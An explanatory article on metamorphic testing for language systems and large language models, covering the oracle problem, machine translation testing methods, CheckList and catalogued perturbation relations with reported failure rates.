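# Metamorphic relations for testing language systems and large language models: the main families, the published catalogues and how relations are implemented

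## How a system can be tested without knowing the right answer

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a system's outputs should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. Software testers use such rules on programs whose individual answers they cannot check. For example, a tester who doesn't know sin(1.234) to fifteen decimal places cannot tell whether a program's value for it is right. But sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

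Testing by such rules is called metamorphic testing. It began in 1998 as a technique for ordinary programs. From about 2018 researchers applied it to language systems such as machine translation, and later to large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the test has passed. The most familiar oracle is a stored right answer. For example, a human annotator labels a film review "positive", and a script compares the program's output with that label. The *oracle problem* arises when no oracle exists or when using one is impractical. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first twenty years by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), illustrates the problem with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. To confirm an answer directly, a tester might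 have to list every path between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points in the network.

Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a team can now build an application on a pre-trained model without collecting labelled data, so it usually has none for testing. Small changes of wording can alter a model's output, so real confidence may take millions of test inputs. Most teams could not pay annotators to label that many, and the annotators might disagree with one another. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, add that tasks such as summarising and dialogue have many acceptable outputs, and that the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs.

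### The proposal of 1998

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, complained that testers valued the tests that exposed an error and usually did nothing further with the ones that passed. They thought this wasteful, because a tester can use a passed test to build new ones aimed at errors that the original would miss. They chose the word "metamorphic" because the new tests evolve from the old.

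Their opening example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. They planted a fault that makes the program skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports 25 in position 6. Searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, should therefore return positions 5 and 7, but the faulty program finds neither number.

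The report also noted that the technique works where testers have no oracle, and cited Weyuker's 1982 argument that testers usually lack one in practice. For the shortest-path program, the tester can swap the two endpoints. If every link in the network runs both ways, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, whatever that distance is. This use soon overtook the original one. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues describe how Le and colleagues used it to test compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Le's team took C programs, deleted the statements that a given input never reached, and checked that the compiled program still behaved the same on that input. With that one rule they found more than 100 faults in two popular compilers, GCC and LLVM.

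### The definition and the four steps

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, who gathered 191 relations for language tasks into a catalogue, use the traditional definition. Let f be the system under test and let x₁ to xₙ be inputs to it, with n at least 2. A metamorphic relation is then an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

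The "if" part, $R_i$, is the *input relation*, and the "then" part, $R_o$, is the *output relation*. In the sine example, the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂).

The condition that n be at least 2 rules out some useful checks. The sine of a number always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that prints 1.7 must be faulty, but this check concerns one input at a time and is therefore not a metamorphic relation. The 2018 review uses a wider definition, which also allows relations in which the new input depends on an earlier output. Suppose the shortest-path program returns a path from a to b that runs through c. The distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of the whole path, but the tester cannot pick c until the program has returned that path. Only seven of the 191 relations in the catalogue need this wider definition. In one of them,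 number 115 in the catalogue (MR-115), the tester uses a question and the system's answer to derive a further question.

Zheng and colleagues divide the procedure into four phases, which in plain terms are these:

1. Choose an input. This is the *source input*. It can come from an existing dataset or a random generator, and it needs no label.
2. Transform it. A procedure, the *input transformation*, turns the source input into one or more *follow-up inputs* that satisfy the input relation.
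3. Run the system on all of them. The source input and its follow-up inputs together make up a *test group*.
4. Compare the outputs. A *comparator*, which may be a line of code or another model, decides whether the outputs satisfy the output relation.

A test group counts as a *violation* if its inputs satisfy the input relation but its outputs fail the comparator's check of the output relation. The *failure rate* is the number of violations divided by the number of test groups run. A violation is a *false alarm* if a person inspects it and finds no faulty behaviour behind it.

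A violation does not show which of the outputs is wrong, and a pass is only weak evidence that the system is correct. A program that printed 0 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin(x). A correct system must satisfy its metamorphic relations, but satisfying even a long list of them may not be sufficient to establish correctness. Chen and colleagues therefore hold in the 2018 review that metamorphic testing eases the oracle problem but can never completely solve it. A few dissimilar relations may still detect most faults. The review cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which an average of three to six relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect.

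### A worked example from language

In natural language inference, a system receives two short texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and chooses one of three labels for the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows logically from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" if they have no clear logical relation.

Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (version gpt-4-1106) a source input consisting of the premise "A man is playing the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis "A man is playing at a concert". They were testing MR-51, paraphrase the text, under which f(x₁) = f(x₂) if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁. The follow-up input changed the premise to "The man plays the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis to "At a concert, a man is performing". GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source input and "entailment" to the follow-up.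 The comparator only has to check whether the two one-word answers match, and the test group is a violation because they differ.

The right answer is "neutral", since the man might be playing into a microphone at home. The paraphrase replaces "playing" with "performing", which arguably shifts the meaning slightly, but neither version of the premise puts him at a concert, so the label should have stayed the same. Cho and colleagues did not need to settle any of this to detect the fault, because two pairs with the same meaning cannot correctly have different labels.

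A language model continues text, so it needs instructions to perform a particular task. Along with the pair of sentences, GPT-4 received instructions that presented them as the premise and the hypothesis and requested a one-word answer from the three labels. Cho and colleagues therefore treat an input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩, where i is the text and p is the *task prompt*. The input transformation changes only i, because a change in the instructions could alter the output for reasons unrelated to the relation. Researchers do study the effects of rewording the prompt, but Cho and colleagues regard that as a separate subject. Keeping the prompt fixed also means that the same relations work on language systems that take no prompt, such as a conventional sentiment classifier.

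Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give a second case in *LLMORPH*, a description of their testing tool. Here the transformation only adds random spaces. They gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. They instructed the model to use only the information supplied and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" after the spaces were added. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. That label is open to dispute, since glaciers do carve cirques, though the supplied sentence does not mention it. The relation is violated whichever answer is correct, because adding spaces should not change the answer.

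### Exact for a square, a guideline for language

For a mathematical function, the relation and its implementation are practically the same thing. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result. A program can compute −x from x and check that the two results are equal, all without judgement. If such a test raises a false alarm, whoever wrote the relation made a mistake.

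Cho and colleagues argue that in language testing, a relation serves more as a guideline. The instruction in MR-35, for example, is "Replace keywords with unrelated terms". Someone has to decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated, and two competent testers will decide differently and write different code. Relations based on paraphrase have the same difficulty, since few paraphrases preserve meaning completely. Comparing the outputs can be just as imprecise. If they are free text, the comparator has to determine whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it will sometimes be wrong. A violation in language testing is therefore evidence of a fault but not proof, and more than a third of the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms.

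Whether a relation holds can depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The source input is "The movie is good", the follow-up input is "The movie is excellent", and the label should stay the same. They present this as replacement by a synonym, although "excellent" is a stronger word than "good". With only three labels, the difference doesn't matter because both sentences are plainly positive. But if the system returned a score from 0 to 1, an accurate system may well score the second sentence higher, and a tester who required equal scores would report correct behaviour as a fault.

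The tester could keep the same two sentences and change the output relation so that the score may rise but must not fall. This would be a *directional relation*, which requires any change in the output to go in a stated direction. The paraphrase test on GPT-4 used an *equivalence relation*, which requires the same output and is the most common type in the catalogue. A *difference relation* requires the output to change, as when someone inserts "not" into a true-or-false question.

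### Labels and adversarial examples

Testing against labels requires someone to supply the expected answer for every input. A metamorphic relation only has to be devised once and then applies to as many inputs as the tester can find. However, it can miss errors that labels would catch. If GPT-4 had answered "entailment" to both versions of the flute pair, both answers would have been wrong, but the test would have passed.

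Metamorphic testing also resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err. The attacker looks for any alteration that works, and one that works on one model may fail on another. Cho and colleagues, for example, mention prompts that break through the safeguards of some language models but have no effect on others. A metamorphic tester instead states beforehand what the alteration should do to a correct system's output, applies it to ordinary inputs, and counts how many test groups pass and fail.

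## Machine translation and the first relations for language, from 2018

Metamorphic testing of language systems began with machine translation. Cho and colleagues searched for papers back to 1998 and found none from before 2018 that tested a natural-language system with stated metamorphic relations. Their catalogue lists 24 relations for translation, drawn from 14 studies. It lists 32 for sentiment analysis, but 20 of those come from a single paper.

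The usual way to grade a machine translator is to compare its output with a reference translation by a human. The standard score, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words the two have in common. References are expensive, and one sentence has many correct translations, so a good output may share few words with the reference. He, Meister and Su write in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) that BLEU also easily overlooks grammatical errors. In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), they add that existing collections of translated sentences make poor tests because developers have already trained their translators on most of them.

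A translation gives a tester more to compare than a one-word label does, because it is a whole sentence with a grammatical structure. The tester can set it beside the translation of a slightly different sentence and look for parts that should match.

*SemMT* (2020), a later paper on translation testing, credits Pesu and colleagues with the first attempt, which translated from English into eight languages. Zhou and Sun built a tool called MT4MT for sentences as simple as "Tom likes Nike". If the tester changes the person or the brand, no more than one word of the translation should change. MT4MT could not handle most real sentences, but later methods were designed to handle them.

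### Swap one word and the structure should stay

Structure-invariant testing, a four-step method that He and colleagues published in 2019, assumes that sentences differing by one word usually have translations with the same grammatical structure.

1. Hide one noun or adjective in the source sentence and ask BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, for likely substitutes of the same part of speech. BERT takes the rest of the sentence into account. A method that relied on word similarity alone might turn "He came to a fork in the road" into "He came to a plate in the road".
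2. Translate the original and all its variants.
3. Run each translation through a dependency parser, a program that labels the grammatical link between each word and the word it depends on, such as "subject of" or "adjective describing".
4. Count the links of each type in the two translations and add up the differences.

If $n_k(t)$ is the number of links of type k in translation t, the distance between two translations is

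$$d(t, t') = \sum_k |n_k(t) - n_k(t')|$$

and the tool reports the pair if d exceeds a threshold. Word order does not enter the sum, so a translator can move a phrase like "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end without raising an alarm.

One of their examples has the source input "I live on campus with smart people" and the follow-up input "I live on campus with tall people". Google Translate put the first into correct Chinese. Its Chinese for the second means "I live on campus, I am tall". He and colleagues print no distance for this pair, but a parse of the two Chinese sentences by hand gives these counts:

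| Type of link | "smart" | "tall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subject | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Noun attached to the verb by a preposition ("people", "campus") | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Preposition or similar word ("with", "at", "inside") | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjective describing a noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Particle between adjective and noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second clause joined to the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
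| Punctuation mark | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Distance** | | | **7** |

He et al. recommend a threshold of about 4 to find as many errors as possible, and the distance of 7 is well above it. The Chinese word for "with" can also mean "and", and a parser that read it that way would give a distance of 5, still above the threshold. A third variant, with "cute people", keeps the structure of the first and has a distance of 0.

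The method misses errors that don't change the counts. If Google Translate had translated "tall" as "rich" and changed nothing else, the test would have passed.

He and colleagues took 200 sentences from CNN articles on politics and business and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator. Each of the tool's reports paired an original sentence with its most divergent variant. The tool produced 92 reports for Google, of which 64 (69.5%) contained a translation error, and 100 for Bing, of which 70 did. When they compared the translations as plain strings of characters instead of parsing them, precision (the share of reports that contain a real error) dropped to 55.0% and 58.8%. A threshold of 15 raised precision to about 86% on Bing, but it produced fewer reports and would have missed the tall student example.

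Some false alarms came from BERT, which could turn "on the way" into "on the fact", and some from parser mistakes. Others arose because both translations were right but had different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

### Swap one word and the rest should stay

*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes TransRepair, which also changes one word but compares the wording of the two translations instead of their grammar. It treats two words as interchangeable if two separate models of word meaning both give them a similarity above 0.9. It swaps only nouns, adjectives and numbers, and a parser removes variants in which the new word has a different part of speech.

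Sun and colleagues generated 21,960 variants from 2,001 news sentences and kept the 4,692 that passed a parser check. They inspected 400 of these by hand and found three bad ones, including "a sort spirit" for "a kind spirit". The 99% precision reported in the paper's abstract comes from this inspection, so it measures the quality of the test inputs, not the share of reported translation errors that were real.

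The comparator has to ignore the swapped word, whose position in each translation is unknown. It therefore finds the stretches where the two translations differ, deletes one stretch at a time from each, and compares every resulting version of the first translation with every version of the second. The highest similarity becomes the score.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the stretches with letters in place of words, using the translations A B C D F and B B C G H F. One similarity measure divides the length of the longest sequence they share, in order, by the length of the longer translation. They share B C F, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Deleting D from the first and G H from the second leaves A B C F and B B C F, with a similarity of 3/4, or 0.75. No other deletion gives a higher similarity. This is below the measure's threshold of 0.963, so the tool would report the pair. The translations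 differ in two places, and swapping a single word would normally change only one.

Sun and colleagues tested Google Translate and a Transformer research translator that they trained themselves, both translating from English into Chinese. By the measure just described, 1,708 of 4,592 variants (37%) fell below the threshold on Google and 1,917 (42%) on Transformer. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 298 by hand. Depending on which of four similarity measures they used, 77% to 81% of the alarms on Google and 88% to 91% of those on Transformer were correct.

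"Correct" has a weaker meaning here than in structure-invariant testing. The judges accepted an alarm if the two translations differed in meaning or tone, or used different characters for a name, even if neither translation was wrong. Some of these inconsistencies plainly matter. For example, Google Translate translated "good" in "Men do good research in computer science" with a phrase meaning "very good", but used one meaning "a lot of" when the subject was "women".

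TransRepair also tries to repair the inconsistencies it finds, by modelling a new translation on a better one among the variants. In the cases that Sun and colleagues inspected, the repairs improved consistency in 87%. They improved translation quality in only 27% and lowered it in 8%, so consistency is only a loose measure of quality.

### Change the meaning and the translation should change

*Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2020) uses a difference relation, which requires two sentences with different meanings to have different translations. It looks for faults that tests for stable translations can miss, such as a translator ignoring half of every sentence.

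Their tool, PatInv, makes the follow-up input either by replacing a word with one that BERT suggests or by removing a word or phrase of more than six letters. It discards suggested replacements that are synonyms or that change the grammar. The comparator checks whether the two translations are identical, character for character.

For example, the tool took a sentence beginning "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" and changed "emerged" to "died". The translator produced the same Chinese sentence for both, in which the South has become a hub. However, a test that flags only identical translations misses many errors, because any difference between the two outputs counts as a pass, even if both are wrong.

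Gupta and colleagues tested the same two translators on the same 200 CNN sentences, translating into Hindi as well as Chinese. They found 308 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 223 in Bing. Their tables for the replacement version add up to 799 reports, of which 452 (56.6%) contained an error. Precision varied widely with the language. Only 3 of the 27 reports on Bing's Hindi translations contained an error. An optional filter, which compares the overall meaning of the two sentences, raised precision to 100% at its strictest setting but left only 28 reports.

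Many false alarms occurred because replacing a word had not changed the sentence's meaning. "This would allow us closer to our goal" is bad English for "this would take us closer to our goal", and a translator can reasonably treat them alike. In another case the tool removed "months" from "Three months later", and the translation software put it back, as a human translator might have done.

### One phrase in two contexts should have one translation

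The other three methods need an altered sentence, which may come out strange. In their 2020 paper, He and colleagues avoid this by taking a phrase from a real sentence and leaving its wording alone. They borrow the idea of referential transparency from programming, where it means that an expression can be replaced by its value without changing what the program does. A noun phrase, likewise, should have much the same translation wherever it occurs. With T for the translator, r for the phrase, and C₁ and C₂ for two contexts around it, the relation is

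$$\mathrm{dist}_r\big(T(C_1(r)),\, T(C_2(r))\big) \le d$$

where the distance covers only the translation of r itself.

Their tool, Purity, uses a parser to find noun phrases of up to ten words, at least three of which carry meaning of their own. It translates each phrase both by itself and within the sentence or longer phrase that contains it. Locating the phrase's translation inside the longer one would be slow and unreliable, so Purity measures the distance between the two by counting the words, or characters for Chinese, that appear in the short translation but not in the long one, ignoring order. In one case, the translator dropped "chummy" from "chummy bilateral talks" when it translated the whole sentence, which left two characters missing and gave a distance of 2.

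Extra words in the longer translation do not add to the distance, but the tool may catch them when the longer text is itself a phrase within an even longer text.

With d set to 0, Purity reported an error if even one character was missing. It found 123 erroneous translations in Google Translate, with a precision of 79.3%, and 142 in Bing, with a precision of 78.3%. For example, Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" acceptably by itself, but after the words "Holmes in" it produced Chinese meaning that Holmes's blood becomes bad. Most of the false alarms at this setting involved phrases with two correct translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world". With d set to 2, 115 of the tool's 122 reports across both translators were real errors.

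### The four methods on the same sentences

Gupta and colleagues and He and colleagues each tested their new method alongside the two older ones on the 200 CNN sentences, translated into Chinese. The table gives each method's precision, with the number of correct reports in brackets. PatInv is the replacement version without the optional filter, and Purity has d set to 0.

| Method | Google, politics | Google, business | Bing, politics | Bing, business |
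|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | 65.3% (34) | 64.7% (33) | 70.5% (36) | 62.7% (32) |
| TransRepair | 64.2% (45) | 61.1% (22) | 70.5% (24) | 55.0% (22) |
| PatInv | 57.9% (92) | 62.5% (90) | 53.1% (92) | 55.2% (91) |
| Purity | 79.8% (87) | 78.8% (67) | 78.5% (99) | 78.0% (78) |

TransRepair does worse here than in its own paper, perhaps partly because the judges now looked for translation errors and not just inconsistencies. Sun and colleagues also could not release their code, so other researchers rebuilt the tool from its description and lowered the similarity required for a swap from 0.9 to 0.8. He, Meister and Su helped develop the other three methods, and in each paper the researchers judged their own tool's alarms. The ranking is therefore less reliable than its precise figures make it look.

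The methods mostly find different errors. Purity found 207 that structure-invariant testing and TransRepair both missed, structure-invariant testing found 155 that the other two missed, and TransRepair found 88. All three found only 14 of the same errors. About 8% of the errors PatInv found overlapped with those found by the two older methods. A tester who used only the most precise method would miss most of what the others can find.

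Ji, Feng and Liu later extended the comparison of structures in *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance* (2021). Starting from 600 sentences, they reported 2,212 errors in Bing, 1,910 in Google and 1,590 in Youdao, a Chinese service, with a precision of around 77%. By the time they submitted the paper, Bing had fixed 32.0% of the errors they reported, Google 15.4% and Youdao 14.3%.

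### Translating there and back

A tester who doesn't read the target language can have the text translated back and compare the result with the original. If f translates from English into German and g from German into English, then g(f(x)) should mean the same as x. The catalogue has several relations of this kind. MR-191 requires the whole text to survive the trip, for example, and MR-188 only its proper names. (Testers of other language systems use the same trip for a different purpose, to paraphrase an input.)

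A failed round trip does not show which direction went wrong. A 2019 paper by He and colleagues gives an example from Zurich Zoo's website, which offered children free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out the birthday when it translated the German into English. If a tester translated a correct English version into German and back, and found the birthday missing, either translation could have dropped it. If only the return translation was at fault, a tester who wanted to check the German would reject a good translation.

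A successful round trip does not prove that a translation is good either. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking the translated manuals of farm machinery, describes early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. The same work found almost no correlation between the BLEU score of a translation and that of its round trip. Later researchers compared meanings instead of matching words, and their round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Such scores are therefore good enough for ranking translation systems, but less reliable for metamorphic tests, which flag single sentences.

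### When the translator is a large language model

There is little evidence of how well the four methods work on large language models. Cho and colleagues tested question answering, inference, sentiment and relation extraction, but not translation. Recent work on language models as translators relies more on round-trip translation.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 texts through each of eight sequences of languages and back to the original language. The texts included abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. A language model then scored the results for errors, with 80 or more counting as fit for use. Open models scored above 88 on sequences of widely used languages and below 50 on languages with little training data.

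They also compared round-trip scores over seven languages with the same models' user ratings on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The rank correlation was high, at 0.94, but it rests on six models, which were really three models with and without extended reasoning. With six items and no ties, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair.

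Errors may cancel out here too, since a capable model might correct its own bad translation on the way back. Skorobogat and colleagues tested sentences chosen to be hard for round trips and found that models kept awkward phrasing instead of correcting it when told to translate faithfully. The models' ranking on these sentences was also close to their general ranking. These results give some support to the rankings, but they do not show that any particular round trip is free of cancelling errors.

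*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation for language models, acknowledges that its round-trip scores do not show which direction of translation failed. The same model translates in both directions, so a low score could mean that it misunderstood the text or that it understood the text but wrote the translation badly. All the source sentences are in English, so the benchmark does not test translation between two other languages.

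Language models also cause problems for comparators that worked well on Google Translate. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that they may refuse to translate or surround the translation with other text, which disrupts automatic scoring. In structure-invariant testing, a remark added to one of two outputs would add grammatical links and could cause a false alarm. In PatInv, a comment added to one of two identical wrong translations would instead hide the error, because the strings would no longer match and the test would pass.

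## Changes that should leave the answer the same: typing errors, synonyms, paraphrase and irrelevant text

Equivalence relations form the largest family in the catalogue. The tester makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error or a paraphrase, and reports a violation if the answer changes. Comparing answers is easier when they are single labels than when they are translations. Making sure that the change should not affect the answer is harder, because nearly every relation in the family is false for some inputs.

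### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. Researchers usually judged a system by its accuracy on examples held back from its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that such examples contain the same biases as the training data, so the accuracy may overstate how well the system works. A single figure also does not show what the system gets wrong.

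A tester who uses CheckList fills in a grid. Each row is a language ability, such as handling negation, and each column is a type of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For example, "I didn't love the food" is negative. Because it needs labels, it is not a metamorphic test.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the output the same, so it checks an equivalence relation.
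- A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline must not make its sentiment more positive. CheckList also uses this term for changes that require a different label, which are difference relations.

Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service looks like this, with failure rates in the cells and a dash where a type of test does not apply:

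| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The tool can generate many sentences from one template. The negation test uses "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with a list of words for each slot. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give twelve sentences, all of them negative. To lengthen the lists, the tester can hide a word and let RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, suggest replacements. For "I really ___ the flight" it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative verbs.

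For the invariance tests on sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues altered real, unlabelled tweets about airlines. They ran them through the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, with these failure rates:

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Replace a neutral word with another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
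| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

They also trained two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify film reviews and ran the same five tests on them. The two models failed between 2.4% and 11.4% of the time, even though they had never been trained for social media and the companies advertised their services for it.

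The minimum functionality tests exposed worse faults. All three services failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service to find out whether CheckList would help people who already tested thoroughly. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults they had not known about. In a second experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with no help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such faults. But they wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the second experiment gives little evidence of the value of metamorphic ones.

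Researchers still use CheckList's alterations. For example, *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) includes them among the kinds of noise a language model should learn to withstand.

### When two answers count as the same

Cho and colleagues call two outputs *syntactically* equivalent if they have the same form and *semantically* equivalent if they have the same meaning. A program can check syntactic equivalence by comparing strings, which is enough for a system that must choose one of three labels. If the system answers questions in its own words, the test must check semantic equivalence, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer.

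The semantic check is less reliable. The usual comparator turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough. Cho and colleagues found that this method could fail to match "unknown" with a differently worded answer that meant the same thing.

If the output is a number, the tester has to decide how much it may change. In CheckList, a sentiment model fails an invariance test only if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.52 to 0.47, the label changes to "negative" but the test still passes, because the probability was already close to 0.5 and moved by only 0.05. A drop from 0.99 to 0.70 also passes because the label stays the same, even though the probability changed much more.

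When the answer is a program, it is sensible to judge sameness by behaviour. Two programs can look quite different and still do the same thing, so comparing their text or apparent meaning is not enough. Zheng and colleagues call this requirement functional equivalence. *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations* describes tests of ten language models that write code, in which the alterations included paraphrasing the prompt.

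### Typing errors, look-alike symbols and capitals

The smallest changes affect single characters. All five relations in this table require an equivalent output. Ribeiro and colleagues used the first example, and the rest are invented.

| Relation | Before and after | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| MR-6, swap characters | "no thanks" → "no thakns" | "How long was the trial?" → "How long was the trail?" |
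| MR-126, keyboard mistake | "Where is the station?" → "Where is the ststion?" | "Where is my car?" → "Where is my cat?" |
| MR-21, visually similar characters | "You idiot" → "You 1diot" | "Who is in room B1?" → "Who is in room 81?" |
| MR-5, add spaces | "Where do penguins live?" → "Where do pen guins live?" | "The manager is nowhere" → "The manager is now here" |
| MR-102, capitals in the question | "Where was Mozart born?" → "WHERE WAS MOZART BORN?" | "Did the treaty help us?" → "DID THE TREATY HELP US?" |

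In each exception, the altered text is good English with a different meaning, so it is not an error for a system to answer it as written. A tester can remove many such cases by discarding those where the altered word is in a dictionary, but this would not catch the room number.

MR-21 comes from tests of content moderation and imitates how users disguise insults to get them past a filter. Users also make keyboard mistakes, but a random space in the middle of a word is less common.

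A single typing error can change a model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues gave BERT a passage on early steam engines, in which Newcomen's designs had a duty (a measure of fuel efficiency) of about 7 million but most engines were closer to 5 million. Asked for the ideal duty, BERT answered 7 million. When the researchers misspelled "duty" as "udty", it answered 5 million. Such misspellings changed its answer in 11.6% of cases.

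A misspelling test is unfair if it gets too many letters wrong. Applying MR-127 (misspell a word), Cho and colleagues' software turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". Cho and colleagues regard a changed answer here as a false alarm, because a person might not recognise the word either. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) deals with this problem by grading each kind of alteration on five levels of severity. The grade depends on how severe the alteration turned out to be, because a program meant to make a mild change may produce a drastic one.

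Capital letters can also carry meaning. MR-153 requires the same sentiment after the tester reverses the case of every letter. But MR-154 requires a stronger sentiment after the tester puts nouns and adjectives in capitals, because people use capitals for emphasis. A system that outputs only "positive" or "negative" can easily satisfy MR-153. But if the output is a score, the two relations can conflict, because reversing the case of an ordinary sentence puts nearly all of it in capitals.

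### Synonyms and abbreviations

MR-8 requires the output to stay equivalent when the tester replaces words with synonyms. Cho and colleagues give the example of "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?", which should have the same answer. They point out that whether the relation holds depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may rightly raise the score.

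The catalogue has several narrower versions of this relation. For example, MR-17 replaces only nouns, and MR-72 replaces words only in the premise of an inference task. Cho and colleagues keep them separate because they may detect different faults.

Replacing a word with a close synonym can change a system's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues had BERT and RoBERTa classify pairs of real questions as duplicates or not, then replaced a word with a synonym or a variant spelling, such as "organized" with "organised". BERT's answer changed for 13.1% of the pairs and RoBERTa's for 12.7%.

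A tester can also shorten a term. In MR-125, a question-answering relation, "Which doctors treat multiple sclerosis?" might become "Which doctors treat MS?", and the answers should be equivalent. The catalogue has similar relations for content moderation (MR-29) and sentiment analysis (MR-147). These relations don't hold if the short form is ambiguous. "MS" can also stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve that a different kind of doctor treats.

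Expanding an abbreviation is often safer than abbreviating a term because it removes ambiguity instead of adding it. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Chan and Keung that treats the relation as symmetric, so a tester can abbreviate a term or expand it. They used it on systems that judge the quality of educational questions and answers.

### Names and numbers

A tester can replace a name with another of the same kind. *Evaluation of Chinese Natural Language Processing System Based on Metamorphic Testing* defines a relation that does this for names and pronouns, and the catalogue has it as MR-13, with an equivalent output. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tweets, "Sharon was your saviour" became "Erin was your saviour", which should not affect the sentiment. (If the names are chosen to suggest different sexes or ethnic groups, the same relation becomes a test for bias, which Cho and colleagues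 left out of their catalogue.)

The relation does not hold if the answer depends on who the person is, since "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Where was Albert Einstein born?" have different answers. The expected result can also depend on where the tester changes the name. Ribeiro and colleagues took pairs of questions about a famous person and put another name in both, which should not affect whether they are duplicates. BERT's answer changed for 11.8% of these pairs. When they changed the name in only one question, the pair should no longer have been duplicates, and BERT failed in 35.1% of cases.

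Many systems repeat part of the input in the output, so a correct output has to change along with the name or number. For these the catalogue uses a looser output relation, "equivalence except for the substitute", which it marks with an asterisk. MR-110, for example, replaces numbers in a passage that accompanies a question. If x[a → b] is the input with a replaced by b, the relation can be written as

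$$f(x[a \to b]) = f(x)[a' \to b']$$

where a′ and b′ are the forms that a and b take in the output. In question answering they are usually the same as a and b. In translation, to which MR-170 applies, they are the translations of a and b.

Suppose a passage reads "The museum opened in 1987 and has 40 rooms", and the tester changes 1987 to 1992. The correct answer to "When did the museum open?" changes to 1992. A test for plain equivalence would report this change as a fault, but the looser relation requires it. The answer to "How many rooms does it have?" does not contain the year, so it must still be 40.

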